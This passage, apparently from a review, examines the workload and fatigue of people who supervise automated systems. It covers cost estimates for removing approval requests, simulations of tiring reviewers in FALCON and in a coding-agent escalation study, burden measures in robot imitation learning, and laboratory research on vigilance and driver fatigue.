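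The paper reports that no feature had a correlation beyond ±0.4, and concludes that even experts struggle to list everything that matters to drivers. But its table contains two larger values, −0.41 and −0.55, both for the second driver and the third kind of override. A correlation of −0.55 would explain about 30% of the variation in a simple linear model. The conclusion is still plausible because most of the variation remains unexplained, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The table may also contain a copying error, since two features have identical figures for the second driver in all three columns.

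### When removing a request repays the work

An invented example shows when it is worth removing a request altogether. Suppose a designer could eliminate one kind of request with 400 hours of engineering. Each of 50 operators receives it three times a day and needs two minutes to deal with it, so together they lose

50 × 3 × 2 = 300 minutes, or 5 hours, a day.

The operators' time saved equals the engineers' time spent after 400/5 = 80 working days, if an hour of each counts the same. If an engineer's hour counts double, it takes 160 working days.

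In this calculation, every request is equally tiring. In the load model used earlier, a request has a load of 1 for a rested operator and more for a tired one. Here, a load of 1 represents two minutes of a rested operator's effort. The table shows how the saving changes when fatigue is included.

| The three requests | Saved per operator per day | Saved by all 50 per day | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
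| All cost the same | 6 minutes | 5 hours | 80 |
| Come with a rest step between them | 7.1 minutes | 5.9 hours | 67 |
| Come in a row | 8.5 minutes | 7.1 hours | 56 |
| Are part of a run of ten | 12 minutes | 10 hours | 40 |

In the last row, removing three requests also shortens the run, which leaves the operator less tired for the remaining work. This makes the total reduction in effort twice what the time saved alone would suggest. The busiest operators therefore benefit most, and a designer who tests the system on rested volunteers will underestimate the benefit.

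The designer pays for the 400 hours of work, but the operators and the deploying organisation receive the savings. Operators save 1,250 hours of clock time over a year of 250 working days. To break even in that year, the designer must recover 32% of the value of those hours, for instance through a higher price. If it can recover only 20%, it will probably leave the request in place, even though removing it would save about three times as many hours as the work takes. Designers who don't pay for operators' time will therefore tend to invest too little in saving it.

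A company that builds its own system pays both the engineers and the operators, so it has a reason to count the 5 hours. But if it pays operators by the hour, the added strain doesn't appear on the payroll. It may then calculate 80 days when 40 would be more accurate, and reject some worthwhile improvements.

The quickest way to remove a request is to let the system act without operator input. This saves operators just as much time, but if the request prevented accidents, it shifts the burden to whoever gets hurt. The 400 hours of work are worthwhile only if that work also replaces any protection the request provided.

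### The work that automation leaves behind

The calculation also assumes that removing some requests doesn't make the others harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it often does. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where computers controlled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

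Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder because operators lose practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the process for months may have become inexperienced again. They also know less about what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation and probably faces an unusual problem that requires more skill than normal.

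Suppose each of the 50 operators also handles two difficult requests a day, and each of these takes a minute longer when operators no longer handle the routine ones. The daily saving falls from six minutes to four per operator, and the 400 hours take 120 days to recover instead of 80. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. The deploying organisation usually has to pay for this training.

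Her argument is strongest where people learn something from routine work that they will need later, such as how a plant responds to a valve. It applies much less to clicking "yes" on a prompt, and removing such prompts probably does little harm to anyone's skill.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They say developers largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. If so, a development team has little reason to spend 400 hours on saving operators' time, because the work won't change its measured results. Users are left with most of the responsibility for catching errors and few good ways to do it.

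Some design proposals would move work back to developers, who could add automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement and let agents finish a unit of work before presenting it for review. Other proposals deliberately give operators more to do. In one, operators would record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that they don't just go along with it. A designer who tried only to minimise operators' effort would reject that step, although it may prevent errors.

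One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, which long use of agents weakens.

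Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't measure how much effort current designs shift to users. Chatrath and colleagues partly answer the complaint about measurement by reporting the review rate alongside accuracy. But their main calculation weights every review equally, however difficult the review is or however tired the reviewer is.

### What to leave with operators

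Some work should stay with operators even if a designer could remove it, partly because operators have local knowledge. A robot's sensors may miss black ice on a pavement, as Basich and colleagues note, while someone who lives there knows where it forms. They cite as an advantage that their system can stay within a person's limits without being given the reasons for them. The designer then doesn't have to anticipate every reason.

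Rare cases may also not be worth automating. If each of the 50 operators received the two-minute request once a month, it would take 20 years for the time saved to equal the 400 hours. The calculation changes if a mistake could be catastrophic. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argues that a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

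Operators may need to keep some routine work to stay good at the difficult work. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. Approving an agent's work is a poor substitute for this practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that putting someone's name in an escalation table doesn't preserve their skill. A firm that wants its staff to be able to audit patient records should therefore have them do some complete audits, although this will take time.

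The last reason to leave a decision with an operator is authority. A hospital may want a clinician to make certain decisions because the clinician is answerable for them, even if an agent makes fewer mistakes. The law also assigns some duties to particular people. Operators may care about their authority too. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. But an operator who has 15 seconds for a decision that takes two minutes to check has very little real authority. If a designer leaves that decision with the operator, the deploying organisation has to employ enough people to allow two minutes for it.

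## Simulations of supervisors who tire

Even with two minutes for each decision, an operator may judge the hundredth case less well than the tenth. Two papers from 2026 simulate this decline to work out how many cases a system should send to a person. Both model the person with a formula, so the results depend on the formula's assumptions about fatigue.

### How FALCON shares out the work

Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, divides 100 or 200 images per session between a classifier and a human expert. Its state consists of the current image and n, the number of images the expert has labelled so far.

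The simulated expert warms up, peaks and then declines:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n₁)² while n is at most n₁

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n₂))) after that

n₁ is the count at which the expert's accuracy peaks, n₂ is the count at which it is halfway between peak and floor, and k sets how steeply it falls. One of the paper's example experts starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and has a floor of 50%, with k = 0.09. In a session of 200 images, n₁ would be 5 and n₂ 100.

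| Images labelled | 0 | 5 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% | 94.5% | 90.7% | 72.5% | 54.3% | 50.5% |

When the expert makes a mistake, they pick one of the wrong labels at random. They are as likely to mislabel an easy image as a hard one, and both tire them equally, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Accuracy can also jump at the point where one formula replaces the other. With the ranges the paper uses for tissue samples, an expert's accuracy in a session of 100 images can drop from 95% on the tenth image to 85% on the eleventh.

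For instance, the designer limits the expert's share of the images to between 55% and 65% so that the classifier handles about 40%. The classifier's share is the "coverage" in the paper's terms.

A neural network learns the policy by trial and error, with a new random expert in each session. It uses the image, the count and its memory of earlier steps to compute the probability of sending the image to the expert, and to estimate how many correct answers and how much expert work remain. Each correct label earns a reward of 1. Training raises a penalty for sending images if the policy sends the expert too many on average, and a penalty for holding them back if it sends too few. The learning method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the policy.

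### What FALCON gained

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods that assume the expert never tires. Each score below is accuracy averaged over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%.

| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar100) | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 | 1.1 |
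| Microscope images of bone (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.5 |

In the reported experiments, FALCON outperformed the earlier methods at every level of coverage on all four collections. Its lead on the tissue and bone images was largest at high coverage, when the classifier handled most of the cases. Among the earlier methods, one that separately trains the classifier and the rule for sending cases to a person did relatively well at high coverage but poorly at low coverage.

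The simulations with everyday objects also varied how fast the expert tired. When the methods had trained on the same kind of expert, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed above 80%, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When they had not trained specifically on that kind of expert, it led by 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points respectively.

Sparing a tired expert can explain little of FALCON's lead, because the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on how many images they have labelled. An expert who labels 80 images gets the same number right on average, whichever 80 they are and whenever they come. At a given coverage, FALCON can therefore lead only by choosing better which images to leave to the classifier, or by keeping the expert's share steadier from session to session. Its lead may grow with fatigue because the earlier methods learn from the expert's answers, and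 a tiring expert's answers are a poorer guide to which images to send to the expert. Memory alone doesn't explain the lead. When Zhang and colleagues added the same kind of memory to one of the earlier methods, it did better at high coverage but worse at low coverage.

The count is more useful for deciding how many images the expert should label. Suppose the expert in the first table works with a classifier that is right 65% of the time, and there is no way to tell which images the classifier will get wrong. The expert's accuracy falls below 65% after about 108 images. If the expert labels 108 images and the classifier labels the other 92, about 78% of the labels will be right, compared with 72% for the expert alone and 65% for the classifier alone. In FALCON's tests, however, the limits largely determine this number in advance.

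The count of images the expert has labelled never falls during a session. It returns to zero only before the next session, to represent a night's sleep. The expert in this example would therefore do equally well whether the 108 images came without a pause or were spread over the whole session. Zhang and colleagues left out short-term recovery to isolate the effect of the decisions to send images to the expert, so FALCON can ration the expert's work but can't learn the value of a break.

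Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a decline measured in people. In a 1997 study, radiologists' recall on mammograms (the share of real cases they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. When the simulated expert was given this decline, without a warm-up, FALCON again did better than the other methods on the tissue images. This shows that the policy can work with a decline of a realistic size, but no radiologist worked with FALCON, and recall is not the same as accuracy over four types of tissue.

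### When more escalation lets more danger through

FALCON's designer chooses the expert's share of the work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what share would be safest when a person reviews a coding agent's actions. He wrote a list of 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. He deliberately included many that were hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server, and some that looked alarming but were harmless.

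A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates actions that score at or above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the others through. Turan first assumed the reviewer made no mistakes. He set a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. With these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total.

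He then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. If ℓ is the number of escalations so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the reviewer's reliability is

r(ℓ) = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C) once ℓ is above C, but never less than 0.2

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until escalations exceed the reviewer's capacity, C. Each escalation beyond C lowers the chance of catching the next dangerous action by two percentage points, so 40 escalations past capacity the reviewer catches one in five. Turan counted an action as dangerous if it needed approval or blocking, and varied the escalation threshold to find the rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

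| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, more oversight makes the system less safe. With a capacity of 25, escalating 80 of the 125 actions lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, and escalating all 125 lets through about 47.

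To see why, suppose the guard adds one escalation at the start of a long list. Every later escalation moves back one place, which has the same combined effect as replacing one fully reliable review with one at 0.2 reliability, a loss of 0.8. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, the extra escalation does more harm than good when its action is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average escalated action behind it. Lowering the threshold adds such actions, because the guard has already escalated the ones it rated riskiest.

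The 80% figure follows from the assumption that reliability drops from 1 to 0.2. For a reviewer who declined like the radiologists, from 78% to 66%, the same reasoning gives about 15%, so nearly any action with a real chance of being dangerous would be worth escalating. Reading mammograms is a different job, but the comparison shows how much the figure depends on the size of the decline.

Turan says that the result follows from the curve he assumed and isn't a finding about real people. He also used language models to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, but only to test how far reviewers agree on what is risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These reviewers did not tire and were not part of the fatigue simulation.

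The order of the list also seems to matter. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through it, the formula would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them at full escalation. Turan's figures are higher, which suggests that many of the dangerous actions came late, when the reviewer was worn out. Two thirds of the actions in his list are also dangerous, presumably a far larger share than a working agent would produce. His rates of 64% and 72% are therefore no guide to where a company should set its threshold. Finding the level at which real reviewers begin to approve carelessly requires records of their approvals.

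A designer without such records could test a policy against many possible curves. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, took a similar approach to a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control. Their simulated driver's fatigue depended on time in the vehicle and on the terrain. Fatigue slowed the driver's reactions, which lengthened the safe stopping distance. Since nobody had measured how time and terrain combine, they wrote several candidate functions and had a program search for a case in which the vehicles came too close. If the program finds none, the design is safe under every candidate for the number of steps searched. They didn't validate the driver model and regarded it as a way to document their assumptions.

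### Errors counted, strain left out

FALCON and Turan's simulation both count only the tired person's mistakes and leave out the strain, a limitation that better curves would not remove.

In FALCON, an expert whose accuracy never falls below 80% is more reliable than the classifier, which was right about 65% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues found no gain from mixing the two. A system free to maximise accuracy would therefore have had the expert label all 200 images, however much strain that caused. The lower limit on the expert's share can add to the strain, because during training it penalises a policy for sending the expert too little work, even when the classifier would do as well.

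Turan's safest policies wear the reviewer out. With a capacity of 10, the reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum at the fiftieth escalation, yet the safest policy sends 80. The reviewer does the last 30 reviews while catching one dangerous action in five. The simulation favours this because a one-in-five chance is better than none and the reviewer's time and effort are free. (His earlier calculation did charge 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for escalating an action that needed approval, which takes just as much reading.)

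If two thirds of the late escalations are dangerous, each of those last reviews prevents about 0.13 dangerous actions on average. A planner that took the reviewer's strain into account would stop asking for these reviews if it gave the strain of each one more weight than this benefit.

### Measures of burden in robot learning

Some researchers in robot learning had quantified the supervisor's work several years earlier. In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a human supervisor, who takes control whenever the robot is likely to go wrong. The original method, DAgger, requires the supervisor to give the right action for every situation the robot encounters, which takes a great deal of time.

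Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = L × (switches of control) + (actions by the supervisor)

where L is the time a switch takes, measured in actions. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20, since each takeover needs a switch at both ends. Taking over twice for ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the supervisor performs 20 actions either way.

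An earlier method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the supervisor when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. It returns control to the robot once the predicted difference falls below the same threshold, so control can switch rapidly back and forth. LazyDAgger uses a stricter threshold for returning control and compares the robot's proposed action with the supervisor's actual action. In three simulated tasks with a trained program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46%.

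In ten trials with a real robot folding cloth and a human supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches from 53 to 21 and raised successes from two to eight. The supervisor's actions rose from 34 to 43, so LazyDAgger has the lower burden whenever a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. In one of the simulated tasks, a switch had to take more than 7.6 times as long as an action for LazyDAgger to have the lower burden.

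*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a budget for how often the robot asks for help, such as in 1% of time steps. The robot asks when its situation is most unfamiliar or when it is least likely to succeed. Ten people tried this method and three others on a simulated task in which three robots each had to thread a ring over a peg. The robots asked for help under every method except HG-DAgger, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. Under HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in.

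| Method | Takeovers | Actions by the person | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | (no game) |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The participants also rated their mental demand and frustration, which neither FALCON nor Turan's simulation could include. They rated both higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than for the other two. The burden formula explains the higher ratings for SafeDAgger, which interrupted people twice as often as LazyDAgger. It doesn't explain those for HG-DAgger, which has a lower burden than LazyDAgger unless a switch takes longer than about 18 actions. People probably found HG-DAgger harder because they had to watch three robots the whole time, which the formula doesn't count.

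The study is small, with ten participants, and its sessions of about ten to thirteen minutes are too short to show fatigue. The formula has no term for fatigue either. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could change over time, for example by falling at night when fewer operators are available. A designer could also lower it over the course of a shift.

Later work still treats fewer requests as less burden. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents asking for guidance only when needed as a way to minimise the human's cognitive load. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the available methods as trade-offs among coverage, safety and expert effort.

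These simulations have changed more in scale than in what they measure. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots that share a smaller group of human supervisors, and tested the approach with four real robot arms and two people. It scores a method by its return on human effort, roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the total time people spend helping. Its best method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

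Hoque and colleagues mention that people who monitor robots are prone to fatigue, but their simulated supervisors all behave identically and never tire. The score also adds up everyone's time regardless of who spent it. In a team of ten, ten hours of help from one person count the same as one hour from each, so a method could get the best score even if one exhausted supervisor did all the work. Recording each supervisor's workload separately would show this.

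## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, taking over and switching

Fleet-DAgger simulates supervisors who never tire, while the FALCON and Turan simulations use formulas for how reviewers tire. Experiments on people can show whether those formulas match how people actually tire. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch machines, and many of their experiments record how the work feels as well as how many mistakes people make. These experiments provide much more evidence on fatigue than on the frustration that Basich and colleagues attribute to frequent changes of level.

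### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth devised a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. These skips, about one movement in 100, were the signals participants had to report. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

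After the first half-hour, people missed more skips, and they did not improve as they kept watching. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Shalev calls it drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% over the first 30 minutes, or roughly one more missed skip every 20 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later studies with many different tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

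The simulated reviewers decline much later in their work than Mackworth's participants did. FALCON's expert improves at first and then holds steady for dozens of images, and Turan's makes no mistakes until reaching capacity. Those reviewers make one decision after another, whereas Mackworth's participants mostly waited, so each pattern may be right for its own kind of work. A designer who used FALCON's or Turan's formula for a job that consists of watching would probably overestimate how long the operator stays alert.

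Participants who took the half-hour break recovered completely, which FALCON's simulated expert cannot do within a session. Another group, who had to wait for a telephone call while they watched, did worse overall. But when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their performance rose sharply, so they could reverse at least part of the decline by choice.

### Failing to see and failing to report

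Someone can miss a skip because they did not see it, or because they thought they saw something and were not sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures how well a person tells signals from other events as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The invented figures below show two ways for the hit rate to fall from 80% to 70%.

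| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the person has become more reluctant to report | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Later, if the person has become worse at telling | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |

According to the National Academies, many studies have found the pattern in the second row, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. A real loss of sensitivity seems to occur only in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are faint, events come quickly or people must hold something in memory. *Beyond detection rate* criticises the many studies that report only hits, because hits alone cannot distinguish the two patterns.

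The reason for a miss makes little difference to safety, since a driver who misses a cyclist endangers them either way. It matters more for assessing the operator's burden. If people report fewer signals only because they have learned how rare signals are, a falling hit rate is not evidence that watching has worn them out.

Performance does not always decline during a long watch. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people monitored three displays and got worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Nobody has fully explained the difference, so results from a single clock face may not apply to a control room.

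Helton and Russell (2015) group the leading explanations into underload (boredom or monotony) and overload (the task drains particular mental resources). Researchers used to favour underload and regarded monitoring as undemanding. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed workload and stress ratings along with brain measurements, and reached the conclusion in their title. Grier et al. (2003) also report that monitoring tasks impose a substantial workload and can be highly stressful. These findings are more direct evidence of strain on the operator than any count of missed signals.

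### Questionnaires for workload and stress

Most of the evidence on how monitoring feels comes from two questionnaires. One is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers often report the unweighted average of the six ratings.

An overall workload score averages six ratings, so it can hide what is wrong with a job. If someone watching a screen rates mental demand, effort and frustration at 75 out of 100 and the other three at 15, and a courier rates all six at 45, both have an overall workload of 45. The frustration rating also covers frustration from any source, so a high score does not show that changes in the level of automation caused it.

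The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) measures three broader conditions. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, by Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, explains what goes into each.

| Condition | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Task engagement | Energy, motivation and concentration |
| Distress | Tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence |
| Worry | Self-focus, low self-esteem and thoughts about the task or other matters |

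Researchers usually give people the questionnaire before and after a task to measure the change. Tired people typically score low on engagement. Matthews reports in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* that prolonged monitoring typically lowers engagement and raises distress.

Sensors do not seem to be a substitute for these ratings, because the two appear to measure different things. Matthews describes a study in which 151 people operated a simulated ground robot while researchers recorded their heart activity, brain waves, blood flow, blood oxygen and eye movements. NASA-TLX scores correlated at 0.61 with distress, but at no more than 0.19 with any of the physical measures. The physical measures were also mostly unrelated to each other, although several helped to predict performance.

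### Fatigue from overload and from monotony

Drivers may say they are tired after fighting the steering wheel for an hour, which researchers call active fatigue, or after watching the car steer itself, which they call passive fatigue. Saxby and colleagues tried to produce each kind in a driving simulator.

Their first study had 108 students, assigned to drives of 10, 30 or 50 minutes. In the active fatigue condition, gusts of wind forced drivers to keep correcting the car. In the passive fatigue condition, the car drove itself, and drivers only watched two red diamonds on the display, ready to press the turn signal control if one changed into an arrow, which never happened. A third group drove normally. The gusts produced the highest workload and raised distress, while automation produced underload and a large loss of engagement.

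The second study, with 168 students, ended each drive with an emergency in which a van pulled out. Drivers were slower to brake and steer only in the passive condition, which gave them the least to do, and not in the condition that overworked them. The passive condition also made a crash more likely. Some of the delay may come from returning to the controls after a period without them rather than from fatigue.

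These results make it difficult to describe the driver's burden with one number per level. Basich and colleagues scored manual control as ten times the effort of supervision. Workload ratings were also higher for manual control, though not ten times higher, but loss of engagement was worst in the automated car. A planner that used automation to give a driver a rest after a windy stretch might relieve one kind of fatigue and begin to cause the other.

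Tired people may also do worst on easy work. Saxby and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which fatigued drivers steered less accurately on straight stretches but not on bends. The drivers may have thought the straight road needed little effort and put in too little. If so, a planner that gives the simplest tasks to the most tired operators will lower their burden but may still get poor work from them.

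### Drivers of automated cars

In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. Their reactions slowed over time. By the end, they were noticing 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The drivers rated the task as demanding and distressing, and found it hard to stay engaged.

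This seems to contradict the finding that an automated car produces underload, probably because the participants had different tasks. Watching two diamonds takes little searching, while looking for hazards means examining every vehicle and pedestrian in view. Both count as supervision on Basich and colleagues' scale, so designers have to specify what the driver is supposed to look for before they can know how demanding supervision will be.

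In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) tested whether drivers cope better when they can choose when to use automation. Participants completed a monotonous 35-minute simulated drive. One group could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time, and the other group had none. During the last five minutes nobody could use automation, and every driver had to respond to an emergency.

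Being able to choose whether to use automation did not reduce drivers' fatigue or stress. Drivers who were already tired before the drive were more likely to switch it on. Matthews compares 44 drivers who used it with 49 who did not. Distress rose more among the users, and it rose most among those generally prone to fatigue.

Comparing users with non-users gives only weak evidence that automation caused the distress, because drivers chose whether to use it. Those who switched it on might have found the drive more distressing even without it. Drivers' responses to the emergency are better evidence, because the researchers decided who had the option to use automation. Drivers with the option were slower to begin steering than drivers without it. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that having the option may itself be distracting.

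In this experiment, people could press a button when they needed to rest. Those who most needed rest pressed it more often, but pressing it did not give them any rest. A firm may therefore not be able to avoid modelling fatigue by giving operators a button and trusting them to rest when they need to.

### Two hours with four drones

Wohleber et al. (2019) ran one of the longer experiments, a two-hour simulation in which 131 psychology students each supervised four drones. Every 15 minutes, each student received seven to nine tasks of each of two main types. In the easier type, students counted green diamonds among other shapes on a map. In the harder type, they distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones, which differed slightly in size and gun length, and checked whether the software had marked the right targets.

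The software proposed an answer each time, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change it. This resembles the approval level. The software was right 60% of the time in half the conditions and 86.7% of the time in the other half.

On the tank task, accuracy fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable software. Students also followed the software's proposals less often as time went on. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016), reports that this drop was smaller when the software was reliable.

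The drop in agreement surprised the researchers, who had expected tired people to save effort by going along with the software. Accuracy also fell. Rejecting a wrong proposal lowers agreement but raises accuracy, and accepting one does the reverse. Only rejecting a correct proposal, or letting it time out, lowers both, so the students must have turned down or neglected more of the software's correct proposals as the session went on.

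A competence-aware system would treat such refusals as evidence that it needed closer supervision, which would add to the work of an operator who was already tired. An exhausted operator might instead stop objecting, and the system would then treat the lack of objections as evidence that it could act alone. Whether this happens probably depends on how much effort it takes to refuse. The students needed about as many clicks to confirm an answer as to change it. A driver supervising an automated car has to notice a problem and grab the wheel to object, but can agree by doing nothing. The drivers who noticed fewer hazards over time would therefore have overridden the car less and less often.

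People may keep noticing signals better when they can act on them, so designers could improve operators' performance by giving them more to do. Wohleber et al. describe an earlier drone simulation, lasting about 32 minutes, in which people got worse at detecting warnings of threats. In a follow-up, participants could use the mouse to destroy each threat they found, and the decline disappeared.

How people felt predicted how well they did over the two hours, but their personality did not. Distressed students performed worse when the task was demanding. Matthews reports the same link in a one-hour version of the simulation with 101 students. Under heavy load, distress correlated at −0.33 with accuracy on the diamond task and at −0.41 with accuracy on the tank task, and people with low engagement left more tasks undone. Doing badly can also make people distressed, so the correlations do not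 show which came first. Still, the results give organisations that deploy automated systems a reason to ask operators how they feel during the shift, and little reason to select them by personality test.

### Does switching frustrate people?

None of these experiments directly tests the claim that repeated changes of level frustrate operators. A direct test would give two groups the same amount of supervising and the same amount of rest, and vary only how often they switched between them. The voluntary automation experiment comes close, because every five-minute period of automation began and ended with a change of level. But people who used automation more often also spent longer watching, so either the switching or the watching could have raised their distress.

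The robot-threading study by Hoque and colleagues offers a better comparison. People took over more than twice as often with SafeDAgger as with LazyDAgger, but performed only 7% more actions. They found SafeDAgger more frustrating, which fits the claim. However, its robots also succeeded less often, which is frustrating in itself, and only ten people took part. People also found HG-DAgger more frustrating than LazyDAgger, even though they took over about as often with both, so frequent switching cannot be the only cause of frustration.

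Interruptions from outside the task provide some indirect evidence. In a simulator study that Matthews describes, drivers had to respond to text messages by typing or speaking. Both raised distress and lowered engagement, typing more so than speaking. After normal driving, people who had been answering messages reacted more slowly to an emergency than those who had not, but after automated driving they reacted faster. In a second study, phone conversations and a trivia game kept drivers more engaged but made no difference to their reactions.

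Answering a text differs from changing the level of automation, because the driver's responsibility for the car stays the same. But the first study shows that an interruption can make a bored operator more alert even if they find it unpleasant. If a designer removed every request that drivers rated as annoying in a questionnaire, drivers might be calmer but slower to brake.

### A fatigue model fitted to people's choices

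The experiments so far measure fatigue before and after a task, or in blocks of several minutes. A planner needs to know how fatigue changes from one request to the next. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) estimated this from a long series of choices that 36 people made between working and resting.

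Work meant squeezing a handle for a few seconds at 30%, 39% or 48% of the person's maximum strength, for 6, 8 or 10 credits. Rest lasted five seconds and earned 1 credit. Credits increased people's pay. In a preliminary round, people had to carry out only a tenth of their choices, and they accepted nearly all the offers of work. In the main round, they had to carry out all 216 choices, and they turned down some offers they had accepted before, particularly the hardest squeeze for the lowest reward. They refused more as their total effort grew.

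In the researchers' model, the value of an offer is

value = R − (RF + UF) × k × E²

where R is the level of reward, E is the level of effort and k is how much this person dislikes effort when fresh. RF is recoverable fatigue, which grows with each squeeze and shrinks with rest. UF is unrecoverable fatigue, which grows with each squeeze and never shrinks during the session. Both start at 0.5, and RF cannot go below that. The higher the value of working compared with the value of resting, which is always 1, the more likely the person is to choose work.

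An invented example, using the hardest squeeze for the lowest reward (E = 4 and R = 4 in the model), shows the effect of the unrecoverable part. Suppose k is 0.15, each squeeze adds 0.04 to RF and 0.01 to UF, and each rest subtracts 0.08 from RF.

| | RF | UF | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| After 10 squeezes in a row | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After 5 rests | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
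| After 25 squeezes in all, fully rested | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The rests make the offer worth taking again after 10 squeezes, but after 25, even a fully rested person has no reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

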